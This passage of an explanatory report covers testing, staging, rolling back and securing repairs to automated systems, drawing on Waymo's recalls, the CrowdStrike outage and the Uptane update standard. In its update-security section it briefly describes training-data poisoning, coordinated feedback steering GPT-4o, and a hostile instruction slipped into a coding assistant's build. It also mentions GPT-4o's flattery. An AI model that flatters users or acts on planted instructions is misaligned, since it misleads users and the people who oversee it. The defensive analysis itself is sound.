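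The totals are also consistent with a second cause. Waymo links 12 citations across its whole fleet to this fault, but Austin alone counted 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Some of these violations may never have led to a citation, and others may have come from a different fault that the hotfix was not meant to remove.

#### The wrong answer of January 2026

On the morning of 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the hotfix, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent its remote staff the question "is this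 a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the stop, and nobody crashed.

The hotfix was meant only to stop cars from setting off because they seemed to be in the way. On East Oltorf Street, the car stopped, waited and set off after a person gave it wrong information, so the hotfix may have worked as intended. But the case counts against the repair if it was meant to make Waymo's cars stay stopped for school buses, as the law requires.

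A test of the driving software alone would probably not have caught this. Engineers would have had to test the cars and the remote staff together, by showing agents real video under normal time pressure and counting their mistakes. Suppose a car requests help at one school bus in 10 and agents wrongly answer "No" once in 100 times. If the car always follows the answer, it will pass one bus in 1,000 illegally, even if its software makes no mistakes. Waymo could lower that rate by training its agents, by making the car request help less often, or by requiring a second opinion before the car moves.

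#### The regulator's question about the remedy

On 6 November 2026, the NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said that most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the hotfix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency will also investigate what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the agency's filing, notes that the total number of incidents is not public. If the agency's count includes the 12 citations in Waymo's filing, at least 13 incidents would have to have come after the fix to make up a majority.

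These later incidents are stronger evidence against the repair than the five in Austin, because every affected car should have had the hotfix by then. But a majority of incidents coming after the hotfix would not by itself show that it achieved nothing. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the hotfix reached every car, while the period afterwards lasted nearly a year. If there were 12 incidents in those nine weeks and 20 in the next 36 school weeks, most would have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have more than halved, so Waymo would have reduced the problem without solving it. The query may also find, as in January, that some incidents had a different cause.

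Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. Safety engineer Philip Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on bystanders because the city doesn't have bus cameras like Austin's.

Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* is much more critical of Waymo. He counts two failed fixes and estimates that its cars' record of school-bus violations may be 10 times worse than human drivers'. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure and does not show the calculation, so it deserves less weight than his argument about testing. He argues that if the fault was new in autumn 2025, Waymo drove its earlier safe miles with different software, and those miles did not predict how the new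 version would behave around school buses. Waymo's filing confirms that the August release brought out the fault. Earlier miles are still useful evidence about the parts of the system that an update doesn't change, but here an unchanged feature began to fail because the predictions it relied on had changed.

### The return of the construction-zone fault

Waymo's construction-zone repair, which had reached every affected car by 29 June 2026, went further than its school-bus hotfix. It changed how the software recognised and prioritised construction zones, and improved how the cars responded to emergency vehicles in possible construction zones.

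Accounts differ on when the cars returned to freeways. According to its NHTSA filing, Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, four days before the last car received the update. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return in July, and Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported it on 29 July. Waymo may have started with a few cars and reopened freeway rides to the public about a month later. The date affects how long the repair appeared to work, because Waymo's next filing counts closed-lane incidents from 1 October, which is 98 days after 25 June and 64 days after 29 July.

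Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites that filing's count of eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. In one incident, three cars drove into an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* dates a construction-zone entry to 5 November. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to overtake Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

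Waymo also changed its operating limits on 6 November to keep its cars away from freeway closures. The three cars that entered coned-off lanes on 9 November did so after that change, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports. A stopgap therefore needs testing too, even if engineers have only hours to do it. They could, for example, check whether the new limits would have prevented each earlier incident.

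California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November and announced the order six days later. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department said the incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions Waymo took after May. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

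#### What could have gone wrong after June

The new incidents are clearer evidence against the June repair than the five Austin violations are against the school-bus hotfix, because Waymo had finished the June update three months earlier. The incidents still have several possible explanations. The June software may never have handled certain closures, or a later release may have weakened a repair that worked at first. Some of the cars may also have been outside the June recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, including some with the sixth generation.

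Engineers could separate the first two explanations by rebuilding the autumn incidents in simulation and running both the June software and the version each car had at the time. If the June version also enters the closed lanes, the repair was incomplete. If it stays out, a later change probably caused a regression. This works only if the simulation reproduces the failure with the version that failed, so engineers should check that first.

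Comparing incident counts is less informative. Waymo's June filing describes 13 entries over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and its November filing lists 11 over the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The similar totals are weak evidence against the repair, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, and by autumn it had a larger fleet and had added freeway service in Austin. A fair comparison would require the number of closures the cars encountered in each period, which Waymo has not given in these filings.

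#### The other recall filed in November

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, 19 November, for cars that did not stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash that led to it. On 8 May, an officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Then passing traffic hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November.

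As in the school-bus fault, the car correctly stopped and then set off too early, but for a different reason. The school-bus hotfix changed how the car balanced two priorities, so it would not help a car that no longer detected an officer. A regression suite could cover both failures if its tests ran until the bus had withdrawn its stop arm or the officer had waved the car on. Engineers could use the same rule in tests for level crossings and other places where a car has to keep waiting.

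Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes when Rivers wrote on 30 November. The DMV will consider lifting its order once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV has not said publicly how many successful encounters would be enough.

### How many clean encounters are enough

The limit of about 3/*n* on the fault rate after *n* clean trips, mentioned earlier, applies to encounters with school buses and construction zones too. It comes from setting the chance of a clean record, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5 per cent and solving for *p*:

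*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives the 3/*n* bound that statisticians call the rule of three. Engineers need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, and about 30,000 to support a claim of fewer than one in 10,000.

If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so engineers would need about 4,700 encounters with no second failure to support the same claim of one in 1,000. If they change the software in response to the failure, the count strictly speaking starts again, because they have a new version. They can keep some of the old evidence if they have good reason to think the change does not affect the other encounters, but the August 2025 release shows how such reasoning can go wrong.

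Few developers can collect this much evidence on the road before an urgent release. Waymo began installing the school-bus hotfix six days after deciding to send it. Even if its test cars had met 300 stopped buses in that time without a mistake, Waymo could have ruled out only failure rates above one in 100.

Showing that a repair has helped is much easier than showing that the fault is gone. Austin had about 1.5 violations a week. If they occurred independently at that rate, two school weeks without one would happen by chance only about 5 per cent of the time, so two clean weeks after the rollout would have been fair evidence of an improvement. Showing that the rate had fallen by at least 90 per cent would take 20 clean weeks, more than half a school year. Both figures assume that the cameras catch every violation and that the cars meet as many buses as before.

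#### Why replayed and related cases prove less

The rule of three works only if the test encounters are independent and resemble those the fleet will meet. Replayed failures satisfy neither condition. If engineers make 3,000 simulated variations of 12 recorded incidents, the variations share the same 12 streets and much of the same traffic. The engineers also designed the repair around those incidents, so success on them is weak evidence that the repair will work in a new one.

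Encounters on real roads can be related too. Of the 13 construction-zone entries in Waymo's June filing, one happened on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Because the cars share their software, they will probably all fail or all pass at a given closure, depending on how well it is marked. Engineers may therefore learn little more from a hundred clean passes through one site than from a few.

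Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If *n* encounters come in groups of *m*, and ρ measures how closely the results within a group agree, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones, the encounters are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose that 30 cars drive past each of 100 construction sites, which makes 3,000 encounters. If ρ is 0.2, they are worth about 440 independent encounters, and a clean record rules out only failure rates above roughly one in 150. If every car at a site always does the same thing, there are really just 100 tests, and the limit is 3 per cent. Engineers would learn more by sending one car to each of 1,000 different sites than by sending 30 cars to each of 100.

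The mix of test cases also matters. Suppose a car makes mistakes only when another priority vehicle is waiting behind it, which happens at one school bus in 100. Then 3,000 ordinary encounters would include about 30 difficult ones, and even if the car handled all of them correctly, its failure rate in that situation could still be nearly 10 per cent. Engineers can deliberately test more of the difficult cases, then use their frequency on real roads to estimate the overall failure rate. But they have to know what makes a case difficult, and that may be what they are least sure of after a new fault.

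### Repairs that break something else

A repair, like an ordinary update, can cause a regression, and an average score may hide it. Suppose engineers test a chatbot on 1,000 questions, and a repair raises the number of correct answers from 900 to 920. The new version may have corrected 20 answers and spoiled none, or it may have corrected 60 and spoiled 40. In the second case, the repair has spoiled 4 per cent of the answers, and people who relied on them will find that the chatbot has got worse. Engineers can detect this only by comparing the two versions question by question.

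The comparison is harder when a model's replies vary by chance. Engineers can estimate this variation by running the old version twice on the same questions. If 15 answers are right the first time and wrong the second, perhaps 15 of the 40 new failures would have appeared without the update. Running each question several times on both versions gives a clearer result but takes several times as much computation.

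In a driving system, engineers can often guess where a regression might appear by looking at what the repair gives lower priority. Waymo's school-bus hotfix made its cars less likely to move out of the way, so the tests should include an ambulance coming up behind a car that is waiting for a bus. After the construction-zone repair, engineers would need to check that the car still avoids other freeway hazards and doesn't mistake a few stray cones for a closure and brake on an open freeway.

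Developers should also consider how serious each new failure is, as well as how many there are. A developer might accept 40 slightly clumsier answers to remove dangerous medical advice, but one new situation in which a self-driving car hits a pedestrian could be reason enough to reject a repair that improves its driving in a thousand others. It is better to set such conditions before seeing the results, because the pressure to release grows once a repair appears to work.

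Longer testing can allow more harm if the faulty system keeps running in the meantime. At the rate Austin recorded, each extra week would have meant another one or two illegal passes. A stopgap can reduce that harm. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or used bus-tracking apps to keep them away from school buses. In its letter of 20 November, the school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. According to Koopman, Waymo refused. By then every affected car had the hotfix, which gave the company some reason to think the problem was over. But it had only three days of experience with the fully updated fleet.

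## Releasing the repair in stages and reaching every copy

Even a thoroughly tested repair may fail in a situation the tests didn't cover. Developers therefore often use a staged rollout, in which a small share of the fleet gets the update first and the rest gets it later if no problems appear. This limits the damage a bad update can do, but the copies still waiting keep the old fault, and some copies never receive the update.

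### How a staged rollout works

*Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the FBI and Australia's cyber security agency, describes the usual order for releasing an update in stages. The developer's own staff use the new version first. A small group of customers gets it next, in what engineers call a canary release. If these customers have no trouble, the developer gradually widens the release.

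How to stage a repair depends on the system. The provider of a hosted model can send 1 per cent of requests to the new version. A robotaxi company can start with cars that have a test driver, then update a few driverless cars in one city.

The first group to receive an update should resemble the rest of the fleet. CISA advises developers to consider differences in hardware, software, connection and location as well as the number of devices. Testing an update on thirty robotaxis in Phoenix, for example, would show little about how it handles fog in San Francisco. But developers also want to start with the copies whose failure would do the least harm, and these are often the least typical. Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many websites, updates one of its systems for non-paying customers first and moves more slowly with the most critical parts, according to its *Code Orange* (2026).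 This protects the customers who would lose most but exposes non-paying ones to extra risk.

Engineers then compare the updated copies with copies still running the old version, using data from the same hours so that a storm or a busy evening affects both groups. They check whether the old fault has gone and look for signs of a new one, such as harder braking, more requests for remote help or more refused questions. CISA also suggests watching social media, where users may describe problems that formal channels miss. Staging doesn't help with a fault that nobody measures, such as the flattery in GPT-4o.

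The developer has to wait long enough at each stage for likely faults to appear. A crash at startup will show within minutes, but a fault that occurs only in rush-hour traffic may not show if the developer updates the first cars on a Friday night and widens the release on Sunday.

Developers should also decide in advance what will stop the release. CISA recommends written limits on acceptable error rates and an emergency stop, which can be automatic. A robotaxi company might pause the rollout if updated cars need help twice as often as the others. If only a few cars have been updated, the increase may be due to chance, but the company can check this while most of its cars still run the old version.

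### Returning to the old version

If a new fault appears, the developer stops the release and returns the updated copies to the earlier version. With a hosted model, this is quickest if the provider has kept the old model running on some of its servers. Otherwise the provider has to reload the old model and gradually move traffic back to it. Cars and phones often keep the previous version in a second storage area, so they can restart from it even if the new one won't start.

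After a rollback, the old version may no longer work with the fleet's data. For example, if an update changed how a chatbot stores its memory of earlier conversations, the previous software may not be able to read the new records. CISA therefore advises developers to plan safeguards against data loss and to check afterwards that the rollback worked. Switching off only the part that changed is sometimes safer. Rollback also requires devices to accept an older version, and attackers can exploit this by forcing a faulty one onto them.

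A rollback brings back the fault that the update was meant to remove. The developer should therefore keep its stopgap ready until the repair is shown to work, and may need to apply it again before restoring the old version. A rollback also can't undo what the new version has already done. If a coding assistant spent a day writing insecure code, that code stays in its users' projects until someone finds and fixes it.

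All this is hard to do for the first time in an emergency. Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own products, so an outage can lock its engineers out of the tools they need to end it. The company has set up backup access to 18 key services and practised using it in April 2026 with more than 200 staff.

### When to stage and when to ship at once

Waiting is costly if the old fault is doing harm every day. A simple model helps to compare that cost with the risk of a bad update. It uses these quantities:

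- *h* is the harm the old fault does per copy per day.
- *q* is the chance that the update brings a new fault.
- *g* is the harm that new fault would do per copy per day.
- *D* is the number of days needed to notice the new fault and reverse it.
- *T* is the number of days the developer waits at the first stage.

Assume that the repair does remove the old fault, and that the first group is so small that harm to it can be ignored. Assume also that the first stage always reveals a new fault, and that the rest of the fleet gets the update as soon as that stage ends without trouble. Shipping at once then causes an expected harm of *q* × *g* × *D* per copy, while staging causes *h* × *T*, because nearly the whole fleet keeps the old fault during the wait. Staging is better when

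*q* × *g* × *D* > *h* × *T*.

Suppose one update in 20 brings a new fault, so *q* is 0.05, and *D* and *T* are both one day. If the new fault would be 10 times as harmful as the old one, the expected harm is 0.5*h* from shipping at once and *h* from staging, so the developer should ship at once. If the new fault would be 100 times as harmful, the expected harm from shipping at once rises to 5*h*, and the developer should stage. The two choices have equal expected harm when *g* is 20*h*.

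If a stopgap removes 90 per cent of the old fault's harm, the harm from a day's wait falls to 0.1*h*, and staging becomes the better choice even in the first case. The developer should also count the stopgap's own drawbacks, such as the trips it prevents.

*g* is the hardest number to estimate because nobody knows what the new fault would be. Developers can base *q* on how many of their past updates they had to reverse, but they can base *g* only on what the changed part of the system controls. An update to a car's brakes could do far more harm than one to its seat heating, even if both have passed their tests.

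#### What a small first stage misses

In the model, the first stage always reveals a new fault, which is unrealistic if the fault is rare. Suppose a company has 3,000 robotaxis, each making 20 trips a day, and updates 30 of them. A new fault that occurs once in 10,000 trips has only about a 6 per cent chance of appearing in the first day's 600 trips. By the 3/*n* rule, a day without the fault would rule out only fault rates above one in 200. If the company updated the whole fleet, the same fault would occur about six times a day.

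If the first stage reveals a new fault with probability *d*, staging prevents an expected harm of only *d* × *q* × *g* × *D*. With *d* at 6 per cent and *g* at 100*h*, this is 0.3*h*, less than the harm from waiting a day. The developer could wait longer, but the 30 cars would need about 50 days to have a 95 per cent chance of encountering the fault. Updating 300 cars on the second day works better, because it gives about a 45 per cent chance of encountering the fault that day. Developers therefore usually widen a release in growing steps, so that common faults appear in the first group and rarer ones in later groups. Some faults will still appear only after most copies have the update, and then the harm depends mainly on how fast the developer can reverse the update.

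### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent its customers' Windows computers a new content file, which defines what the software looks for, and the file made the computers crash. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* reported that the file had affected 8.5 million devices by then. The crashes disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Computers that were offline until the file was withdrawn were not affected.

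The cause was an ordinary bug. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company had defined a type of check with 21 inputs, but the code on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the last input, so the software never looked it up. The July file required a specific value, so the software tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. The program that checks files before release was also written for 21 inputs, and it approved the file. The 12 automated test cases had missed the problem because they too accepted any value for the last input.

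CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But neither protection applied to content files, which the company sent out quickly so that its software could recognise new attacks.

That speed is useful during an attack, but the July file was meant to gather data on possible new techniques as part of regular operations. In the model's terms, *h* was small and *g* was enormous. Computers crashed the next time Windows sent the software a certain kind of routine notification, so releasing the file to a first group would probably have revealed the fault almost at once, and even an hour's wait before the wider release would have been well worthwhile.

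*D* was also much longer than 78 minutes. Withdrawing the file protected only computers that had not yet received it. A computer that keeps crashing may not stay on long enough to download a correction, in which case someone has to repair it by hand. About 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the file was released. This was close to a full recovery, since the number online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week.

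After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing content files in stages too. Each file goes to a canary group and then to successively larger groups. The company waits after each step to collect data, and reverses the release if problems appear. Customers can now choose when and where to install these files. CrowdStrike also made its software check that an input exists before reading it, and hired two outside firms to review the code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) cited the outage in the joint guide on safe deployment it published that October, as an example of what a bad update can do worldwide.

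#### The same gap at Cloudflare

Cloudflare had a similar gap 16 months later. It released software in stages but sent settings changes to its whole network within seconds. On 18 November 2025, an automatic update to the machine-learning classifier it uses to detect bots caused serious failures for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, another instant change affected 28 per cent of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare had rushed that change to protect customers from a newly found weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites, which was a better reason to hurry than CrowdStrike had.

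AI developers can easily repeat this mistake, because system prompts, filter rules and routing thresholds look like settings even though they can change a system's behaviour as much as new software. Cloudflare now releases most changes to settings gradually and reverses them automatically if its measurements get worse. If its software can't read a new file, it keeps using the last one that worked. The company says the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its systems detected the problem.

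Even this safety work carried a risk of new faults. Cloudflare (2026) reports that it had another outage in February 2026 while replacing a manual task with an automated one as part of the same programme.

### How updates reach cars in practice

#### Avride

Avride, a self-driving car company, recalled its driving software in August 2026 because its cars could change lanes or swerve without leaving enough room for a vehicle beside them. It owns and operates all 223 affected vehicles, and an operator who can take over is on board whenever they use public roads. Avride reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that it released the repair in several updates between January and March 2026, and that the last, released on 26 March, had reached every affected vehicle by 27 April.

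The recall also covers a July update that warns the operator of a possible collision in case the behaviour returns. This update had reached 60 per cent of the fleet by 8 August. NHTSA's letter, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), gives 31 August as the date for the remaining vehicles.

Avride took about a month to finish installing the March update in 223 vehicles and planned about seven weeks for the July one, although it had no owners to persuade. Waymo installed its freeway repair in 3,871 cars in 13 days. Avride does not explain its pace, which may have been deliberately slow. Having operators on board made waiting less dangerous, but Avride concedes that the fault could leave them too little time to react.

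#### Volvo

Volvo recalled cars in 2025 because an over-the-air update had introduced a brake fault, according to NHTSA. The update was meant to correct rear-view cameras that could fail while reversing in some of its cars. The brake fault affected hybrid and electric cars in driving modes that slow the car by recovering energy through the motor. If a driver coasted downhill for at least 1 minute and 40 seconds without touching the pedals, the brakes could fail completely.

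According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), Volvo traced the fault to brake software it had released on 25 April. It received the first report of the failure on 13 May but could not reproduce it until 11 June. It warned owners the next day and launched a software repair on 16 June, 52 days after releasing the faulty version. In an amended filing with NHTSA, Volvo listed three related accidents, with no injuries.

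A short first stage would almost certainly have missed this fault. The first report came after 18 days, even though the software was available to thousands of cars. The US recall covered 11,469 vehicles, so a first group of 1 per cent would have had about 115 cars. With only three known accidents, that group would most likely have had no accidents. A test that included long descents would have been more likely to find the problem. Volvo's case also shows why *g* can be much larger than *h*, since a driver can look over their shoulder when a camera fails but has few options when the brakes fail.

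Volvo depended on owners to install the repair over the air or take the car to a dealer. By 15 July, a month after the repair's release, about 1,000 cars still did not have it, and NHTSA issued an urgent public warning. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V392* (2026) gives Volvo's later counts of unrepaired cars as 375 in October, 141 in January 2026 and 82 at the end of April. Volvo had by then repaired over 99 per cent of the cars, but the remaining 82 still had a potentially fatal fault ten months after the release.

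Other recalls have also left a few vehicles uncorrected. Rivian recalled 24,214 cars because their hands-free driving software could misidentify other vehicles. By its April 2026 report it had corrected all but 65, and three months later it had corrected one more, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V585* (2026). Some of the remaining cars may be out of use and pose little danger, but a completion rate doesn't distinguish them from cars that people drive every day.

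### Reaching the copies an update misses

#### Devices that are offline

The developer can require devices to check for urgent updates whenever they reconnect, before they resume any risky task. A household robot that has been off for three months might stay still until it has checked.

A stricter approach is to give risky features a time limit. For example, a car that has not reached the developer's servers for 30 days could turn off hands-free driving but otherwise work normally. This limits how long an unknown fault can persist, but it takes the feature away from people in areas with poor reception, and a fault in the developer's own servers could disable it for everyone. If a car rarely connects, a dealer can install the update by hand, as Volvo's dealers could.

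#### Owners who decline

Owners may put off an update because installing it can take the car out of use for an hour, or because an earlier update removed something they liked. Volvo's recall also gave them a safety reason. It covered cars that had downloaded the faulty brake software, so an owner who had ignored the camera repair never had the brake fault. Delay is still a bad policy for most safety updates, but developers can't expect owners to trust every update if some make the car worse.

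A notice that explains the danger will probably persuade more owners than one that promises "improvements". The notice should also tell them how to protect themselves until they install the update. NHTSA told Volvo owners to switch off the two driving modes that could trigger the fault, which removed most of the risk without new software. According to the agency, Volvo had advised them not to drive at all until they installed the update. An owner who needs the car for work is more likely to follow the milder advice.

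A developer may also be able to install an update without asking, or switch off the faulty feature remotely. This is easiest to justify when the fault endangers people who never agreed to the owner's delay, and much harder when the fault is in a chatbot's tone. Forced installation also removes a safeguard, because owners who wait act as an unplanned later stage of the rollout, and a fault in the update can be found before it reaches them.

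#### Customers who stay on an old version

Businesses often keep using an older version of a model because they have tested their products with it. A newer version might answer in a different format and break their software, or give worse advice in their field. These businesses knowingly accept old faults to avoid new ones, but they may not know about a fault that the provider found after they chose their version.

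The provider can backport the correction, which means adapting it for older versions. CrowdStrike did this after its outage, preparing its repair for every Windows version of its software from 7.11 onwards, so customers did not have to move to the newest release. Backporting is harder for a language model. If the correction involves further training, the provider has to train and test each old version separately, and each may react differently. A filter outside the model can cover several versions at once, although one tuned to one model's mistakes may work less well on another's.

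The provider of a hosted model could also move all customers to the corrected version. That would remove the fault at once but break the promise of a stable version, and it might disrupt services that people rely on. For less urgent faults, the provider can tell customers what is wrong and set a date for retiring the old version. CISA recommends giving early warning of such retirements, which leaves customers time to test the replacement.

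More customer control can also slow a correction. If most customers wait for others to try each update first, the first groups stay small and rare faults take longer to find. Providers can let customers delay routine updates but allow less delay for urgent ones.

#### Downloaded weights

A developer can't withdraw weights it has published. People may also have trained the model further and published the result under another name, and these versions can still have the original fault.

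Besides publishing corrected weights, the developer can put a clear warning on the old ones, ask the websites that host them to do the same, and contact the businesses it knows are using the model. If retraining will take weeks, it can publish a filter or a revised system prompt for use in the meantime. These steps help users who want the correction but do not affect those who never hear of it or who prefer the old behaviour. People can also remove a filter from a model they run themselves.

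In the model, *D* has no upper limit for these copies, so even a small chance of a serious fault justifies a long wait before publication. A developer can offer the model from its own servers, where it can still correct every copy, and publish the weights after a few months of use. This will not reveal every fault, since people use downloaded models in ways that a hosted service does not allow, but it gives the developer a chance to repair the common ones first.

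## Protecting the update channel from outsiders and insiders

An attacker who takes over a robotaxi company's update channel can change every car in the fleet, rather than just one. The company's work to make updates fast and complete would also help the attacker. Even someone who can only block updates can do harm, because the cars then keep faults for which the company already has a fix.

Uptane, a standard for securing software updates in road vehicles, lists four goals an attacker may have, from least to most severe: reading an update, preventing its installation, making part of a vehicle fail, and taking control of the vehicle. An attacker who reads an update can compare it with the previous version to find out which weakness the manufacturer fixed, then exploit that weakness in cars that have not yet installed the update.

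### Where an attacker can get in

An attacker can compromise an update before it is built by manipulating the data used to train the model. For example, when OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks to train GPT-4o, a large group of people coordinating their clicks might have been able to steer the model. Developers also train models on text from the web, and *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) notes that attackers can poison that data too.

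Attackers can also tamper with an update through the build system, which turns source code, settings and weights into the file that devices install. Suppose an outsider adds a hostile instruction to a coding assistant's source code. If nobody notices, the build system packages the instruction with the rest of the product, and the company signs it and sends it to users, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a key or break into a server.

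Other attackers try to break into the servers that tell each device what to install, or to steal the signing keys, which would let them approve their own updates. They can also intercept the traffic between the servers and a device, or tamper with a device directly. A stolen key can affect every copy of the system, whereas tampering with a device usually affects only one.

A hosted model takes fewer steps to compromise. An attacker only has to edit the live system prompt or send users' messages to different weights, and users' devices can't block the change.

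### How signing works

Developers use digital signatures so that devices can recognise a genuine update. The process has three steps:

1. The developer runs each file in the update through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing a single byte of the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share one.
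2. The developer lists these hashes in a small file, the manifest, and uses a secret number, the private key, to calculate a signature for it.
3. Each device holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. The device checks the manifest's signature, calculates the hashes of the files it has downloaded, and installs them only if everything matches.

A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the private key approved these exact files. It doesn't show that the files are the newest, that they belong together, or that the software in them behaves well.

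### Attacks that work despite a valid signature

Suppose release 7 of a robotaxi's software makes the car drive past stopped school buses, and release 8 fixes this. Release 7 still has a genuine signature, so an attacker who can reach the cars may be able to send it again and bring back the fault. The Update Framework's *Security* describes this as a rollback attack. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting release 7 to the cars as the latest version, so they never detect that a fix exists.

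An attacker can also combine genuine parts from different releases, such as the prediction software from release 8 and the planning software from release 7. Each part has a valid signature, but nobody has tested them together. Waymo's school-bus fault showed that an untested combination can be dangerous even when nobody intends harm.

A thief with the signing key can approve any software. The thief might also carry out a fast-forward attack by announcing a release with a huge version number, such as one million. Cars that accept this number will then reject the developer's real release 9, because their defence against old versions treats it as out of date.

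### How The Update Framework and Uptane respond

The Update Framework is a general design for update systems. It starts from the assumption that attackers will sometimes steal keys, so it limits what each key can do and how long anyone should trust it. It divides the work of signing among four roles, which Uptane also uses:

- The targets role signs the list of files, with their sizes and hashes.
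- The snapshot role signs a record of which lists are current, so that a device can tell which files belong together.
- The timestamp role signs a short statement identifying the latest snapshot.
- The root role signs the list of keys that the other roles may use, and replaces a key if someone steals it.

Every signed statement has a version number and an expiry date. To find an update, a car first downloads the timestamp statement, which leads it to the current snapshot, then the list of files, and finally the files. The car rejects any statement with a lower version number than the one it already holds, which prevents a rollback attack. If an attacker mixes files from different releases, they won't match the snapshot.

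The expiry date limits how long a freeze attack can go undetected. If the timestamp statement is valid for one day, an attacker can hide a new release for at most a day before the car can detect a problem. The car still can't get the update while the attacker blocks it, but it can warn its operator or switch off risky features.

This protection requires the developer to sign a new timestamp statement every day, even when it has nothing to release. If the signing system fails over a weekend, healthy cars may treat the update channel as suspect. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls this requirement the most controversial part of The Update Framework because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. The objection is weaker for a system that can injure people, since an attacker who withholds a safety repair can do as much harm as one who reinstalls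 the fault.

A computer has to sign the timestamp automatically, so the timestamp key stays online, where a thief can reach it more easily. The Update Framework therefore gives such keys little power. Someone who stole only the timestamp key could delay the discovery of new releases but could not approve a malicious file. The developer can keep the more powerful keys offline and bring them out only for a release.

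A developer can also require several signatures. Suppose it has three keys and requires any two of them, and a thief has a 1 per cent chance of stealing each key, independently of the others. The chance of getting at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if a single key were enough. The developer can also lose one key and still release updates. These benefits disappear if one person holds all three keys or keeps them on the same computer.

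#### Two sources that have to agree

Uptane adapts this design to cars, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. It splits the update service into two repositories. People control the Image repository, which holds the approved software and changes fairly rarely. The Director repository is automated and selects which of the approved software each car should install. The car's main computer accepts an update only if both repositories have signed matching information about it.

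An attacker who takes over the Director can therefore choose only from software that the manufacturer has already approved. A release counter on each file stops the attacker from choosing an older version, and a list of compatible hardware stops them from sending a file to the wrong kind of computer. But the attacker may still be able to choose files that don't work together.

Uptane's *Best Practices* describes a stricter arrangement for companies that run their own fleets, such as car rental firms. Their cars can require approval from the manufacturer's two repositories and from a Director that the fleet's owner controls. With this setup, an attacker who takes over one Director can't mix files from different releases. But the cars can't install anything until both the manufacturer and the owner approve it, which could delay an urgent repair.

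Each car also sends the Director a signed report of the software on each of its computers. The Director checks the report against its own records before choosing an update. The reports can help a manufacturer find cars that have not received a repair.

Malware inside a trusted package and attacks on the build system are explicitly outside Uptane's scope. Uptane protects an update on its way to the car, so it would deliver the hostile instruction in the earlier example. The standard suggests combining it with tools such as in-toto, which records who carried out each step of a build and what they produced.

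### Going back to an old version safely

The defences against rollback attacks also make it harder for a developer to undo a bad update. Uptane's *Exceptional Operations* explains that, by default, cars reject information with a lower version number than they have already received, and software whose release counter is lower than the previous one.
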